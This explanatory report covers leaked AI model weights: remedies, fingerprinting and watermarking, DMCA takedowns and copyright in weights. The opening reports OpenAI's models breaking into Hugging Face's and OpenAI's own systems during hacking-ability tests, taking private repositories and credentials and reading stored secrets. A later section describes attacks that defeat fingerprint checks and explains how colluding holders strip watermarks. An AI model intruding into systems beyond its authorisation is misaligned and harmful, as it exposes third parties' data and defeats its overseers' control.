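Hugging Face stores private models as well as public ones, so a break-in there could expose the unreleased work of many developers at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but the notice gave no separate assurance about private ones. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face had published a technical report by the end of the month which said the intruders had reached only one particular set of customer assets. If that is right, they did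 not gain general access to customers' private models.

According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and reached credentials for its working systems. The credentials may have been the greater danger, because an intruder with a host's passwords may be able to open files that the first break-in didn't touch. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials.

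The models also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. No weights are known to have left either company. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to confirm what the models had done in both companies' networks and how they had affected others.

A developer that uploads an unreleased model to a host relies on the host's security as well as its own. This is sensible for many small developers, who would probably protect the file less well themselves. It makes less sense for a company that already runs its own data centres.

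### What developers can do about shared copies

None of the remedies for shared copies would have prevented the NovelAI leak, because the intruder took the weights from the company itself. Hosted access is the surest remedy for the other leaks. If Meta and Mistral had let people use their models only over the internet, LLaMA and miqu could not have leaked by the routes they did.

Customers would have lost the ability to keep their data in-house and modify the weights as they liked, which was what Mistral was offering them. They would also have had to accept the developer's rules about what the model may answer. Hugging Face ran into this problem when it investigated the July intrusion. It first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept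 the credentials in the logs inside the company.

Researchers lose more, because some of their work needs the weights themselves. They also cannot repeat an old experiment once the developer has changed or withdrawn the model.

A developer that has to hand out copies can hand out fewer. In the example above, cutting the number of holders from 500 to ten reduces the chance of a leak from 92% to 5%. The developer can also require each customer to keep the file on one server that only a few employees can read, which does little more than inconvenience the customer. A short list is worst for those left off it, who tend to be small firms and independent researchers because large companies and well-known universities are the easiest to vet. One independent researcher, Shawn Presser, worked out within days that Meta's default settings were making LLaMA look worse than it was.

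Contracts work best against a known person who has something to lose and has not yet spread the file. Five days after xAI sued Li, the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). The order required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from generative AI work at xAI's competitors until xAI had confirmed that its files were gone. Such an order might contain a leak that is still on one person's laptop, but it could not have recalled miqu from the many people who had downloaded it. Strict contracts also expose customers to legal fees, inspections and the risk of liability for one employee's mistake. Universities may refuse such terms, especially if the developer wants a say over what their researchers publish.

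The most ambitious remedy is confidential computing, which uses hardware that can run a model without revealing the weights to the hardware's owner. The developer sends the customer the weights in an encrypted file. The customer's processor has a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine and its administrators cannot read. Before releasing the key, the developer's server requests a signed report from the processor identifying the software running in that area. If the developer has approved that version, the server sends the key and the processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The model can then answer the customer's prompts on the customer's premises. With such a system, the employee who leaked miqu would have had only an encrypted file to upload.

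The protection depends on the hardware resisting people who have physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD server chips using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between the processor and its memory. A spy in a customer's data centre might attempt this, though an enthusiastic employee is unlikely to.

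Customers need recent, expensive processors for this, and they can no longer alter the weights freely. This restricts researchers nearly as much as hosted access does, unless the approved software includes tools for fine-tuning the model or recording what happens inside it. The developer would then have to prevent anyone from using those tools to copy the weights out a little at a time.

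## Identifying a leaked model and tracing its source

A developer that finds a suspicious model online has to work out whether the model is its own and, if so, whose copy leaked. These questions need different evidence. Every copy of LLaMA came from the same training, so a resemblance to LLaMA can link a file to Meta but not to a particular recipient. Identifying the recipient requires something that differs between copies. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on models that several parties train together, treats proving ownership and identifying a recipient as separate capabilities.

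### Comparing weights

A file's hash identifies only exact copies. Fingerprinting instead looks for features of a model that survive quantisation, fine-tuning and merging.

The test that linked miqu to Llama 2 uses the order of the units in each layer. Zhu and colleagues also tried it on 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-weight Llama, and it found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of these was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model whose makers had trained it on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as were used to train Llama 2.

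Anyone who knows about this test can defeat it by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. In Llama-type models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and shuffling has to move both sets together or the model stops working properly. The new test pairs up the units of two models twice, once with each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still identified a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers had replaced part of a layer and retrained that part from scratch. Unlike the simpler test, it has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate, but the rate was as hoped on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

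In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight fingerprinting methods on 149 models and model set-ups from seven base models. The table gives results for five of the methods. The middle columns show how likely each method is to score a pair of related models higher than an unrelated pair, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the share of related pairs, across all kinds of alteration, that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs.

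| Method | What it compares | Quantised | Fine-tuned | Merged | Caught at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDF | How widely the weights vary in each layer | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% |
| HuRef | Products of certain weights | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 94% |
| REEF | Activity inside the model as it reads text | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 63% |
| MET | Answers to ordinary prompts | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 36% |
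| TRAP | Answers to specially constructed prompts | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 23% |

A developer that can download the suspicious file should compare the weights. But nobody in this test tried hard to hide a model's origin, and Zhu and colleagues found alterations that evade HuRef.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a search of the whole internet. Suppose 100 of 100,000 public models descend from a leak. PDF would flag about 99 of those 100, along with about 1,000 unrelated models, so fewer than one in ten of its matches would be right. PDF works much better on a model that the developer already has another reason to suspect.

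Two fingerprinting methods from 2026 use a model's internal activity. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models represent refusal, and it assigned all 76 altered models to the correct family out of six. Quantised models were the easiest to place and merged ones the hardest. The task was fairly easy, though, because the test included no models from outside those six families.

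*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models' later layers favour in response to 250 factual prompts. An 8-bit copy had a similarity of 0.92 to its original and 4-bit copies had 0.82 to 0.85, but two different models reached 0.81. The margin for identifying a 4-bit copy like miqu is therefore very thin. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base, so a high score may mean only that two developers used similar data.

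### Comparing answers

If someone runs a leaked model as a hosted service, the developer can see only its answers. This is sometimes enough. In 2024 such a comparison helped to expose Llama3-V as an uncredited derivative of another openly available model, and its makers withdrew it, according to Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*

It is usually much less reliable than comparing weights, as the table shows. MET's overall accuracy was 89% in the tests by Shao and colleagues, but a program that always answered "unrelated" would have scored about 85%, because they checked each model against 13 possible sources, of which at most two were correct.

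Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, got better results by scoring a suspect model's answers with the developer's original model. They calculated how probable each token of the answers was under the original and under three unrelated models. The original should assign a descendant's answers higher probabilities than the others do. At a 3% false-alarm rate, the method caught between 89% and 93% of the descendants of three reasoning models, about as many as HuRef did. For three ordinary chat models, it caught between 54% (Llama 3.1) and 100% (Qwen2.5). Quantised copies stayed close to the original, fine-tuned ones drifted a little and merged ones drifted most. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as supporting evidence, not proof.

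A developer can also train its model in advance to give an odd answer to a secret question. Some of these planted answers are fragile. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning completely erased one older scheme, Chain&Hash. Merging the model with a mathematics model quickly erased Chain&Hash and one other scheme, but KinGuard's own planted knowledge survived merging almost intact.

A host that expects such a question can do more to defeat the check. Nasery and colleagues tested ten identification schemes, most of which use planted answers, against an attacker who knew how the schemes worked but not the secret questions. One of their attacks discards the most probable tokens at the start of every answer. If the secret answer is "Paris", the model has to begin with something else, but ordinary users still get a useful reply. The attacks defeated every attempted check for eight schemes,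 94% of checks for the ninth and 65% for the tenth.

### Links, logs and marked copies

None of these methods can identify which of several identical copies leaked. The simplest way to find out is to give each recipient a personal download link and log which account used it, when, and from what network address. The developer can then rule out anyone who first downloaded the file after the leak appeared. But the log doesn't record what recipients did with the file afterwards, and the link is not part of the weights. The person who leaked LLaMA revealed their link only by carelessly leaving it in the torrent.

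A developer can put a watermark in the weights themselves. If 1,000 holders each have a copy, the developer could number them and write each number in binary, which takes ten bits because 2^10 is 1,024. Holder 613 gets the code 1001100101. For each bit, the developer secretly picks a group of weights and changes them all very slightly in that holder's copy, raising them for a 1 or lowering them for a 0. When a copy leaks, the developer compares those weights with the original and reads off the holder's number.

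Users discussing miqu on Hugging Face asked whether the leaker had removed Mistral's watermark by quantising the file. Mistral itself had reportedly distributed quantised copies, and quantising, which rounds the weights, does not necessarily destroy a watermark. Suppose the developer raises each weight by 0.001 and someone then rounds the weights to the nearest 0.02. The rounding hides the change in any one weight, but its errors mostly cancel out over many weights. Averaged over 10,000 weights, the typical error is about 0.00006, so the change of 0.001 is still easy to detect.

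Fine-tuning and merging can disturb the mark more, and ten bits leave almost no room for mistakes. If the last bit of 613 flips, the code becomes 612 and the developer accuses an innocent holder. With a 5% chance of misreading each bit, it would read the whole number correctly only 60% of the time. It can correct errors by storing each bit several times and taking a majority vote:

| Copies of each bit | Total length | Chance of reading the number correctly |
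| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 bits | 60% |
| 3 | 30 bits | 93% |
| 7 | 70 bits | 99.8% |

### Holders who pool their copies

Majority voting doesn't help against holders who work together. Suppose that holders 613 and 580 compare their files:

- Holder 613: 1001100101
- Holder 580: 1001000100

The files differ only where the fifth and tenth bits are stored, so the two holders have found part of the watermark. If they take the fifth bit from the first file and the tenth from the second, they get 1001100100, which identifies holder 612. Storing each bit seven times doesn't prevent this, because all seven copies differ between the files and the pair can swap them together. *BlackCATT* (2026) describes standard watermarks for tracing copies as inherently vulnerable to this attack.

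The usual defence is a longer code of a kind invented by the mathematician Gábor Tardos. For each position in the code, the developer randomly chooses the probability of a 1, favouring values near 0% or 100%, and then draws each holder's bit with that probability. When a copy leaks, the developer scores every holder against it. Suppose the probability of a 1 at some position is 10%, and the leaked copy has a 1 there. Holders who also have a 1 gain 3 points, and those with a 0 lose a third of a point. Over the whole code, an innocent holder's gains and losses tend to cancel out, but colluders accumulate points because they had to take each bit from one of their own copies.

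Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, proved that this length is enough:

*length* = 23.79 × *c*² × ln(*n* / *ε*)

Here *n* is the number of holders, *c* is the largest number who might collude, and *ε* is the acceptable chance of accusing any innocent holder. For 1,000 holders and a 1% chance, the code needs about 1,100 bits to withstand two colluders, 6,800 for five and 27,400 for ten. A large model has room for a code of this length. At 10,000 weights per bit, the code for two colluders would use 11 million weights, less than 0.2% of a model with 7 billion weights.

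The proof assumes that colluders cannot change the positions where their copies agree. People who hold a model's weights can change any of them, so they might fine-tune the whole model to try to damage the rest of the code. They may also find it harder to locate the differences. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding noise to mask where the watermark is.

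In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) combined a Tardos-style code with a way to mark each copy without training it separately. The developer trains a set of small add-ons once, one for each symbol at each position of the code, and merges a different combination into each customer's copy. With six symbols and eight positions, 48 add-ons would give almost 1.7 million possible codes. The system is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router selects the networks that process each input. A secret phrase for each position of the code makes the router pick a particular group of networks, which reveals the symbol at that position.

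In tests on five models, the system identified the right customer up to 100% of the time from the weights and at least 98.8% of the time from output token probabilities. It works only if nobody outside the company has the unmarked original. It would not have worked on miqu because miqu had no router.

### Why a trace may not lead to a name

Even a perfectly read watermark identifies only the leaked copy, not the person who leaked it. Laarhoven and de Weger define a "user" as one marked copy, so one person with two copies counts as two users. Shared copies matter more for leaks, because many people may have access to one customer's file. If a thief breaks into that customer's systems and publishes the file, it still carries the customer's mark. To identify the leaker, the developer needs the customer's access logs, a confession or a court order.

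Marks in customers' copies are little help when an intruder takes the developer's own copy, as happened to NovelAI. A missing mark could suggest that the file came from inside the company, or that someone had removed the mark. The developer could also mark its internal copies, but this would identify the server the file came from, not the intruder. If a spy keeps the file secret, the developer has no leaked copy to examine.

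Tracing starts after the weights have leaked, so it can prevent a leak only by deterring people. It is most likely to deter someone who has a job or reputation to lose, knows that the copy is marked, and believes that the developer would act. It does little to deter someone who applied for access under a false name.

Meta could trace the link in the LLaMA torrent only to the name on an application, which would not prove who had posted the files. Meta also had little to gain from publicly naming a researcher, since that would not have brought the files back and might have put off the academics it was trying to attract. Meta may have dealt with the person privately, or the name may have been false.

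Mistral seems to have got further. Within three days of the upload, Arthur Mensch knew that the leaker was an employee of an early-access customer. If every customer had a differently marked copy, the watermark could have identified the company. It could have identified the employee only if each employee had a separate copy, so the customer probably told Mistral that an employee was responsible. Mistral had good commercial reasons not to name the company, since doing so would have embarrassed a paying customer and might have worried the others.

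## Takedown notices and what they achieved

Stability AI, NovelAI and Meta all asked websites to remove models or tools for obtaining them. They relied mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that lets copyright owners get material taken offline without going to court.

### How the procedure works

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the steps:

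1. The copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and gives the location of the copy. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swears to be acting for the owner.
2. The host promptly removes the material or blocks access to it.
3. The host informs the user who uploaded it.
4. The user may send a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
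5. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the copyright owner has sued the user by then.

The sender of a takedown notice does not need a lawyer or a registered copyright, but the owner of a US work has to register it before suing. A developer that has not registered its weights may therefore get a copy removed within a day, then have to register quickly so that it can sue if the uploader objects. This assumes that copyright covers weights, which is disputed.

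To contest a takedown, an uploader must file a counter-notice that gives their name, address and telephone number and consents to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Few people who post leaked weights under a pseudonym would want to do this. Counter-notices rarely succeed in general. GitHub restored less than 1% of the projects it removed in 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 19,276 GitHub Projects Last year*. Most of the notices may have been justified, but some users with a good case probably gave up.

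### Why hosts usually comply without judging the claim

A host that follows the procedure doesn't have to pay damages for its users' copyright infringement. It can legally ignore a notice, but it then loses this protection, and GitHub puts the possible damages at up to $150,000 for a single claim. Wrongly removing one user's files usually costs a host much less. Investigating a notice can also be expensive, since a host may need an expert to determine whether a file contains leaked weights. GitHub writes that it does little more than check whether a notice meets the law's minimum requirements, and leaves the two sides to evaluate the merits of the claim.

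The sender of a takedown notice to GitHub normally has to list every fork (a user's own copy of a repository on the site) it wants removed. If the repository and its forks number more than 100, the sender can instead state that it has reviewed a representative number and believes that all or most of them infringe. GitHub may then disable the repository and all its forks. Van der Sar, in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, describes a notice of November 2026 that listed only four files, from a program that unlocks paid features in game software. GitHub applied it to about 102,000 repositories, more than twice as many as all its takedowns affected in 2025.

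Hosts gained more freedom to resist takedown notices in March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. The court held that an internet provider is not liable for infringement merely because it serves customers who may infringe. GitHub, which had supported the provider, summarised the standard as "conscious, culpable conduct, not mere awareness". TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* predicted that GitHub would not fundamentally change its policy, and the November case suggests it was right.

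### Notices to Hugging Face

Hugging Face publishes the takedown requests it receives. Its index for June 2022 to July 2024 has 15 entries, including one from NovelAI, one from Meta and two from Stability AI. Another Stability AI request, from July 2023, is in the site's folders but missing from the index.

Stability made its first takedown request in October 2022, over Stable Diffusion 1.5. It soon withdrew the request, and Hugging Face removed nothing. julien-c had written that Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request, which left it some discretion. The published record of Stability's request is 104 bytes, about one sentence, which is consistent with an informal complaint.

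NovelAI's request of 22 November 2022 is longer, at 1.4 kilobytes. It probably concerned the leaked checkpoints, since NovelAI had complained to Google about them ten days earlier. Whatever Hugging Face removed, NovelAI's weights remained on the site. A year later, the maker of OrangeMix released a new model there and openly listed the leaked models among its components.

It is also unclear whether NovelAI ever asked anyone to remove Anything V3, the best-known model thought to descend from its own. A user pasted the complaints to Google into a discussion on that model's page, as if they applied to it. Another user replied that Anlatan, NovelAI's owner, had not sent the uploader a notice.

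Hugging Face lists Meta's takedown request under 6 March 2023, three days after the LLaMA torrent appeared. Probably in the same case, a Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, reported that Meta wanted the site to take down a Space, a small application that visitors can use in their browsers. Meta called the Space an unauthorised distribution of its property. Hugging Face said it was investigating and asked Meta and the Space's owner to comment in public. It also linked to a discussion in a separate repository called LLaMA, but a visitor later found that the page was unavailable. Hugging Face or the repository's owner may have removed the repository.

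Stability's takedown request of 6 July 2023 most likely concerned copies of SDXL 0.9, which appeared on torrent sites that week. If so, the request soon lost most of its purpose, because by 9 July anyone could download the weights from Stability's own page.

The index contains no takedown notices from Mistral in the five months after miqu leaked. That fits Arthur Mensch's mild public response, though the missing Stability entry shows that the index is incomplete.

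### Notices to Google and GitHub

NovelAI's two complaints to Google concerned notebooks on Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers. Google's complaint form did not accept Colab notebook addresses, so NovelAI had to supply a Google Drive address instead.

On 30 November 2022, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository and 23 listed forks. It objected to the project's front page, which linked to leaked files, and to a folder containing hydra, Anlatan's backend software. Removing the repository would make the leaked files harder to find but would not delete the linked copies. GitHub first gave some or all of the owners a chance to make changes, so some of the 24 repositories may have stayed online without the disputed material.

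The list also suggests that users rename projects to avoid such searches. The main repository had "ImageAI" in its name, but 16 of the 23 forks still had "NovelAI", so the owner had probably renamed the project after most people forked it. Anlatan said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code.

Meta's notice to GitHub (Meta, 2023) had a wider effect. OpSec Online sent it on Meta's behalf on 20 March 2023 to complain about llama-dl, Shawn Presser's script for downloading LLaMA. The notice stated that a representative number of forks had been reviewed, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

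None of this removed any weights. By then the script downloaded them from Presser's own copy on Cloudflare's storage service, and GitHub could not delete that copy. Anyone who had saved the script could keep using it while Presser's copy stayed online, and people could still download the weights by torrent without it. Meta's claim was also weaker than one against someone hosting LLaMA, because Presser had written the script himself.

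| Date | Sender and host | Target | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 October 2022 | Stability AI to Hugging Face | Weights | Model stayed up |
| 12 November 2022 | NovelAI to Google | Notebooks distributing weights | Unclear |
| 22 November 2022 | NovelAI to Hugging Face | Probably weights | Unclear, but derived models remained |
| 30 November 2022 | NovelAI to GitHub | Links and company code | GitHub acted on the notice, after letting owners make changes |
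| 6 March 2023 | Meta to Hugging Face | A LLaMA application, perhaps also weights | A LLaMA repository later disappeared |
| 20 March 2023 | Meta to GitHub | Download script | GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories |
| 6 July 2023 | Stability AI to Hugging Face | Probably weights | Unclear |

### The Claude Code source leak

A leak of source code in 2026 put GitHub's procedure under much greater strain. On 31 March, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its programming tool, and accidentally included a source map, a file that programmers use to trace compressed code back to the original. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that outsiders used the file to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that the team had made a mistake in a manual step of the release process.

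Copies reached GitHub within hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic sent a notice about one repository and its forks, and that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. The figure refers to repositories, though heise online's *Claude Code Leak* and Jenkins describe it as 8,100 separate requests.

Many of the repositories GitHub disabled contained no leaked code. Some were forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which contains examples and documentation. A developer known as Theo lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for the tool. Cherny said disabling these forks was unintentional, and within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks.

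The narrower request covered 97 repositories, about 1% of the original 8,100. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic had got more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" removed, but the narrower request suggests that far fewer contained the leak. It also casts doubt on Anthropic's review. If only 97 of the 8,100 repositories infringed, a random sample of ten would have had an 89% chance of containing no leaked code, so even a small random check would probably have exposed the mistake.

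Anthropic had used the procedure before. In March of the previous year, GitHub had applied a notice from Anthropic (2025) to 438 repositories. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (theinnovationattorney) describes a similar code leak the month before that notice.

The Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python. Mondaq reported that the new version, Claw-Code, appeared before GitHub could process the takedown requests. About 100,000 users bookmarked it, and it was still online when Jenkins wrote about it on 30 April. Its makers say it contains no Anthropic code. Jenkins notes that no court has tested whether it infringes, and that Anthropic's claim is uncertain because AI reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code.

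A programmer or an AI model can get around a takedown notice for leaked source code by reading the code and writing a different program that does the same job. Nobody can do this with the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The closest equivalent is to distill the leaked model, which requires computing power and may lose some of the model's abilities. Removing direct copies therefore protects weights more than it protects code.

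Weights are also harder to repost. The Claude Code file was about 60 megabytes, so almost any website could store it, while the LLaMA package was nearly 4,000 times larger. Fewer sites will host a larger model for free, so its developer has fewer sites to watch.

### Copies that notices do not reach

Nobody can take a torrent down, but the DMCA also covers search engines and other services that link to content, so a developer can ask them to remove links to the torrent. This makes the torrent harder to find but does not stop people who already have the link. theinnovationattorney makes a similar point about Claude Code, which also spread on decentralised platforms where no single company could remove it.

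A developer also can't send a useful notice about a copy it doesn't know exists. Someone may keep the weights on a laptop, or a company may use them on its own servers without telling anyone. A renamed file may be public but hard to find. With a merged model, the developer has to work out whether it contains their weights and what share of the result they can claim.

Some hosts ignore notices. The U.S. Copyright Office says that a foreign website may be liable under U.S. law if it targets American users, and that some other countries have similar takedown procedures. If the site doesn't respond, the developer may have to use the law of the country where the site's owners, servers or users are. By the time the developer has hired a lawyer there, others may have downloaded the model and posted it elsewhere.

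Each takedown notice covers only the material it identifies, so even a cooperative host may soon have another copy. The users who promised to upload miqu again if Hugging Face deleted it could have forced Mistral to keep searching the site and sending notices.

### What removal can still do

How much harder it becomes to find a copy depends on how quickly the host removes each new one. Suppose that people upload copies at random times, at an average rate of *r* per day, and that each copy stays online for *t* days. The chance that someone who searches at a given moment finds nothing is

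*P*(no copy online) = *e*^(−*r* × *t*)

Some invented rates show why even fairly prompt removal may do little while a leak is popular. If people upload five copies a day and each is removed after one day, a searcher would find at least one copy more than 99% of the time. Removal after two hours would reduce this to 34%. Removal works much better once interest has faded. With one upload every ten days and removal after a day, a searcher would find a copy only 10% of the time.

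Notices may also reduce the number of uploads. To keep their legal protection, hosts must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. A developer can also ask a US federal court for a subpoena that requires the host to identify an uploader, though the host can only hand over the information it has. None of the three developers is known to have sought one over leaked weights.

Some people stop after one notice. The developer of the game tool in the November 2026 case removed the disputed files within days and later stopped maintaining the project. The loss of a maintainer would matter less for leaked weights, which keep working without one.

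Businesses are easier to deter than hobbyists. A company that sells a service has a public name and money to lose, and it usually depends on cloud providers that respond to complaints. After receiving a notice, it can't plausibly claim it didn't know the developer objected. A notice is much less of a threat to a company that uses the model secretly in-house, because the developer has to discover the use before it can send one.

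Much of this deterrence may exist without notices. The maker of Midnight Miqu told users that the model was suitable only for personal use, although Mistral had publicly asked only for attribution.

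## What legal rights a developer has in leaked weights

A developer can claim rights in a takedown notice without proving them. In its notice to GitHub, Meta described itself as the owner of copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights in LLaMA, and identified the work only by its name and a link to the blog post that announced it. No court is known to have ruled on a developer's claim over leaked weights, under copyright or any other law, so lawyers must reason from cases about AI-generated pictures, song lyrics and ordinary software.

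To compare the possible rights, suppose a company downloads a leaked language model from a torrent, fine-tunes it, runs it on rented servers and sells a writing assistant. The company has never dealt with the developer, and its customers receive only the model's answers.

### Copyright in the weights

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably does not cover weights. Their argument has four steps:

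1. Copyright requires a human author.
2. An automatic process sets the weights.
3. The developer's choices of data and design do not appear in the weights as expression.
4. Copyright excludes things that are purely functional, as weights probably are.

US copyright law firmly requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his program, the "Creativity Machine", listed as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed that the law requires a human author, as Penn Libraries recount. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. But a developer would name its engineers as authors, and Thaler's case did not settle whether they contribute enough to the weights to qualify. In 1988, the UK gave copyright in computer-generated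 works to whoever makes the arrangements needed to create them. A developer might fit that description, though no court is known to have applied the rule to weights.

Under the Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance, copyright protects a work only if a person exercised "creative control" over it and "actually formed" its creative elements. The guidance compares a prompt for an image generator to instructions for a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training, in which the developer picks the data and the method and a program then calculates billions of numbers. But the guidance is about AI output, and the Office does not appear to have published a decision on weights.

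The best reply is that nobody chooses the individual ones and zeros in software either. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, the digits that the computer runs. Copying object code still infringes copyright, as a US appeals court held in 1983 in Apple's suit against Franklin, a rival computer maker. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates something a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. This difference is real, because a programmer who changes a line of source code knows what the new object code will do, but a developer who adds a book to the training data can't foresee which weights will change or how.

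Developers make creative choices about data. NovelAI chose Danbooru's tagged illustrations and apparently left out the comics. A court could treat a careful selection as an original compilation, like an anthology of other people's poems. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters makes the trainer an author of the weights. Scraping most of the public web involves little selection, and the paper suggests that specialised data for fine-tuning is more likely to qualify for protection than the data for a general model.

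But a right in the training data would not automatically extend to the model. Unlike an anthology, which shows the poems its editor picked, NovelAI's weights don't show anyone which pictures the company picked. Henderson and Lemley point out that US courts expect a derivative work to be substantially similar to the original, which a file of weights rarely is.

The functional argument is the least convincing of the four on its own, because software is functional too. Many of the cases that limited protection for software involved rivals who had copied one element, such as an interface, to make their own programs compatible, whereas someone who downloads leaked weights copies everything. Henderson and Lemley again respond that weights, unlike programs, are not written by people, so the dispute is again about authorship.

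The case against copyright in weights is therefore strong for a large general model and weaker for a small one that its makers fine-tuned on carefully chosen material. Chambers and Partners' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes weights as the product of training "rather than human authorship", but accepts that code written by people may qualify for copyright. On that view, NovelAI had a much stronger copyright claim to its leaked backend software than to the models leaked with it.

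If copyright covers the weights, the company in the example infringed it by downloading the file and again by copying the file to its servers. It probably also infringed by supplying pieces of the file to other people through its torrent software. The developer could seek damages and an order closing the service. If copyright does not cover the weights, copyright law did not prohibit any of this. A licence restricting the model to research would not help the developer much either, because a copyright licence only permits things the owner could otherwise forbid.

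### Whether the weights contain other people's works

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The answer affects what a developer owes to artists and publishers but does not settle who owns the weights.

In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion but abandoned its claims about the training itself at the end of the trial. In a further High Court ruling that December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge, Joanna Smith, had the order record that Getty had abandoned those claims, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them.

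Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a British rule against importing or dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy. Smith accepted that an article can be intangible. She also found that both offering the weights for download in the UK and downloading them there counted as importing them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty lost because "an infringing copy must be a copy" (quoted in Chambers and Partners' *Getty Images v Stability AI*), and the finished model did not store Getty's pictures. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* reports that Smith rejected Getty's argument that it was enough for the copying to coincide with the making of the model.

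A rough calculation helps explain her finding. Stable Diffusion learned from more than two billion pictures, and the v1.3 checkpoint that researchers received was 7.7 gigabytes. That is three to four bytes per picture, about enough for a three-letter word. The model can't contain most of its training pictures, though it may have memorised a few that appeared many times.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new and important. Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No decision from that court is known.

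The music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. Users could get the lyrics from OpenAI's models with very simple prompts, such as asking for the text of a named song, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025) and did not require GEMA to show which weights held them. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied Germany's exception for text and data mining to the preparation of training data but not to the training of the model.

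OpenAI appealed, and MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* predicted that the case would depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. The appeal was still pending when the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The court again treated memorised works in a model as copies, and this judgment is not final either.

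The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Smith decided the London case on the basis that Stable Diffusion held no copies, while the Munich court found particular lyrics in OpenAI's models. Taylor Wessing notes that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US suit by authors over the training of Llama, did not analyse whether weights are copies.

Neither European ruling gives a developer ownership of its weights. Rights in a memorised song belong to the songwriter or publisher. A developer could try to use the Munich reasoning by making its model memorise text the developer had written, then claiming that anyone who copied the weights had copied the text. Henderson and Lemley consider this idea but doubt that developers would argue it in court, since it would help the authors who are suing them.

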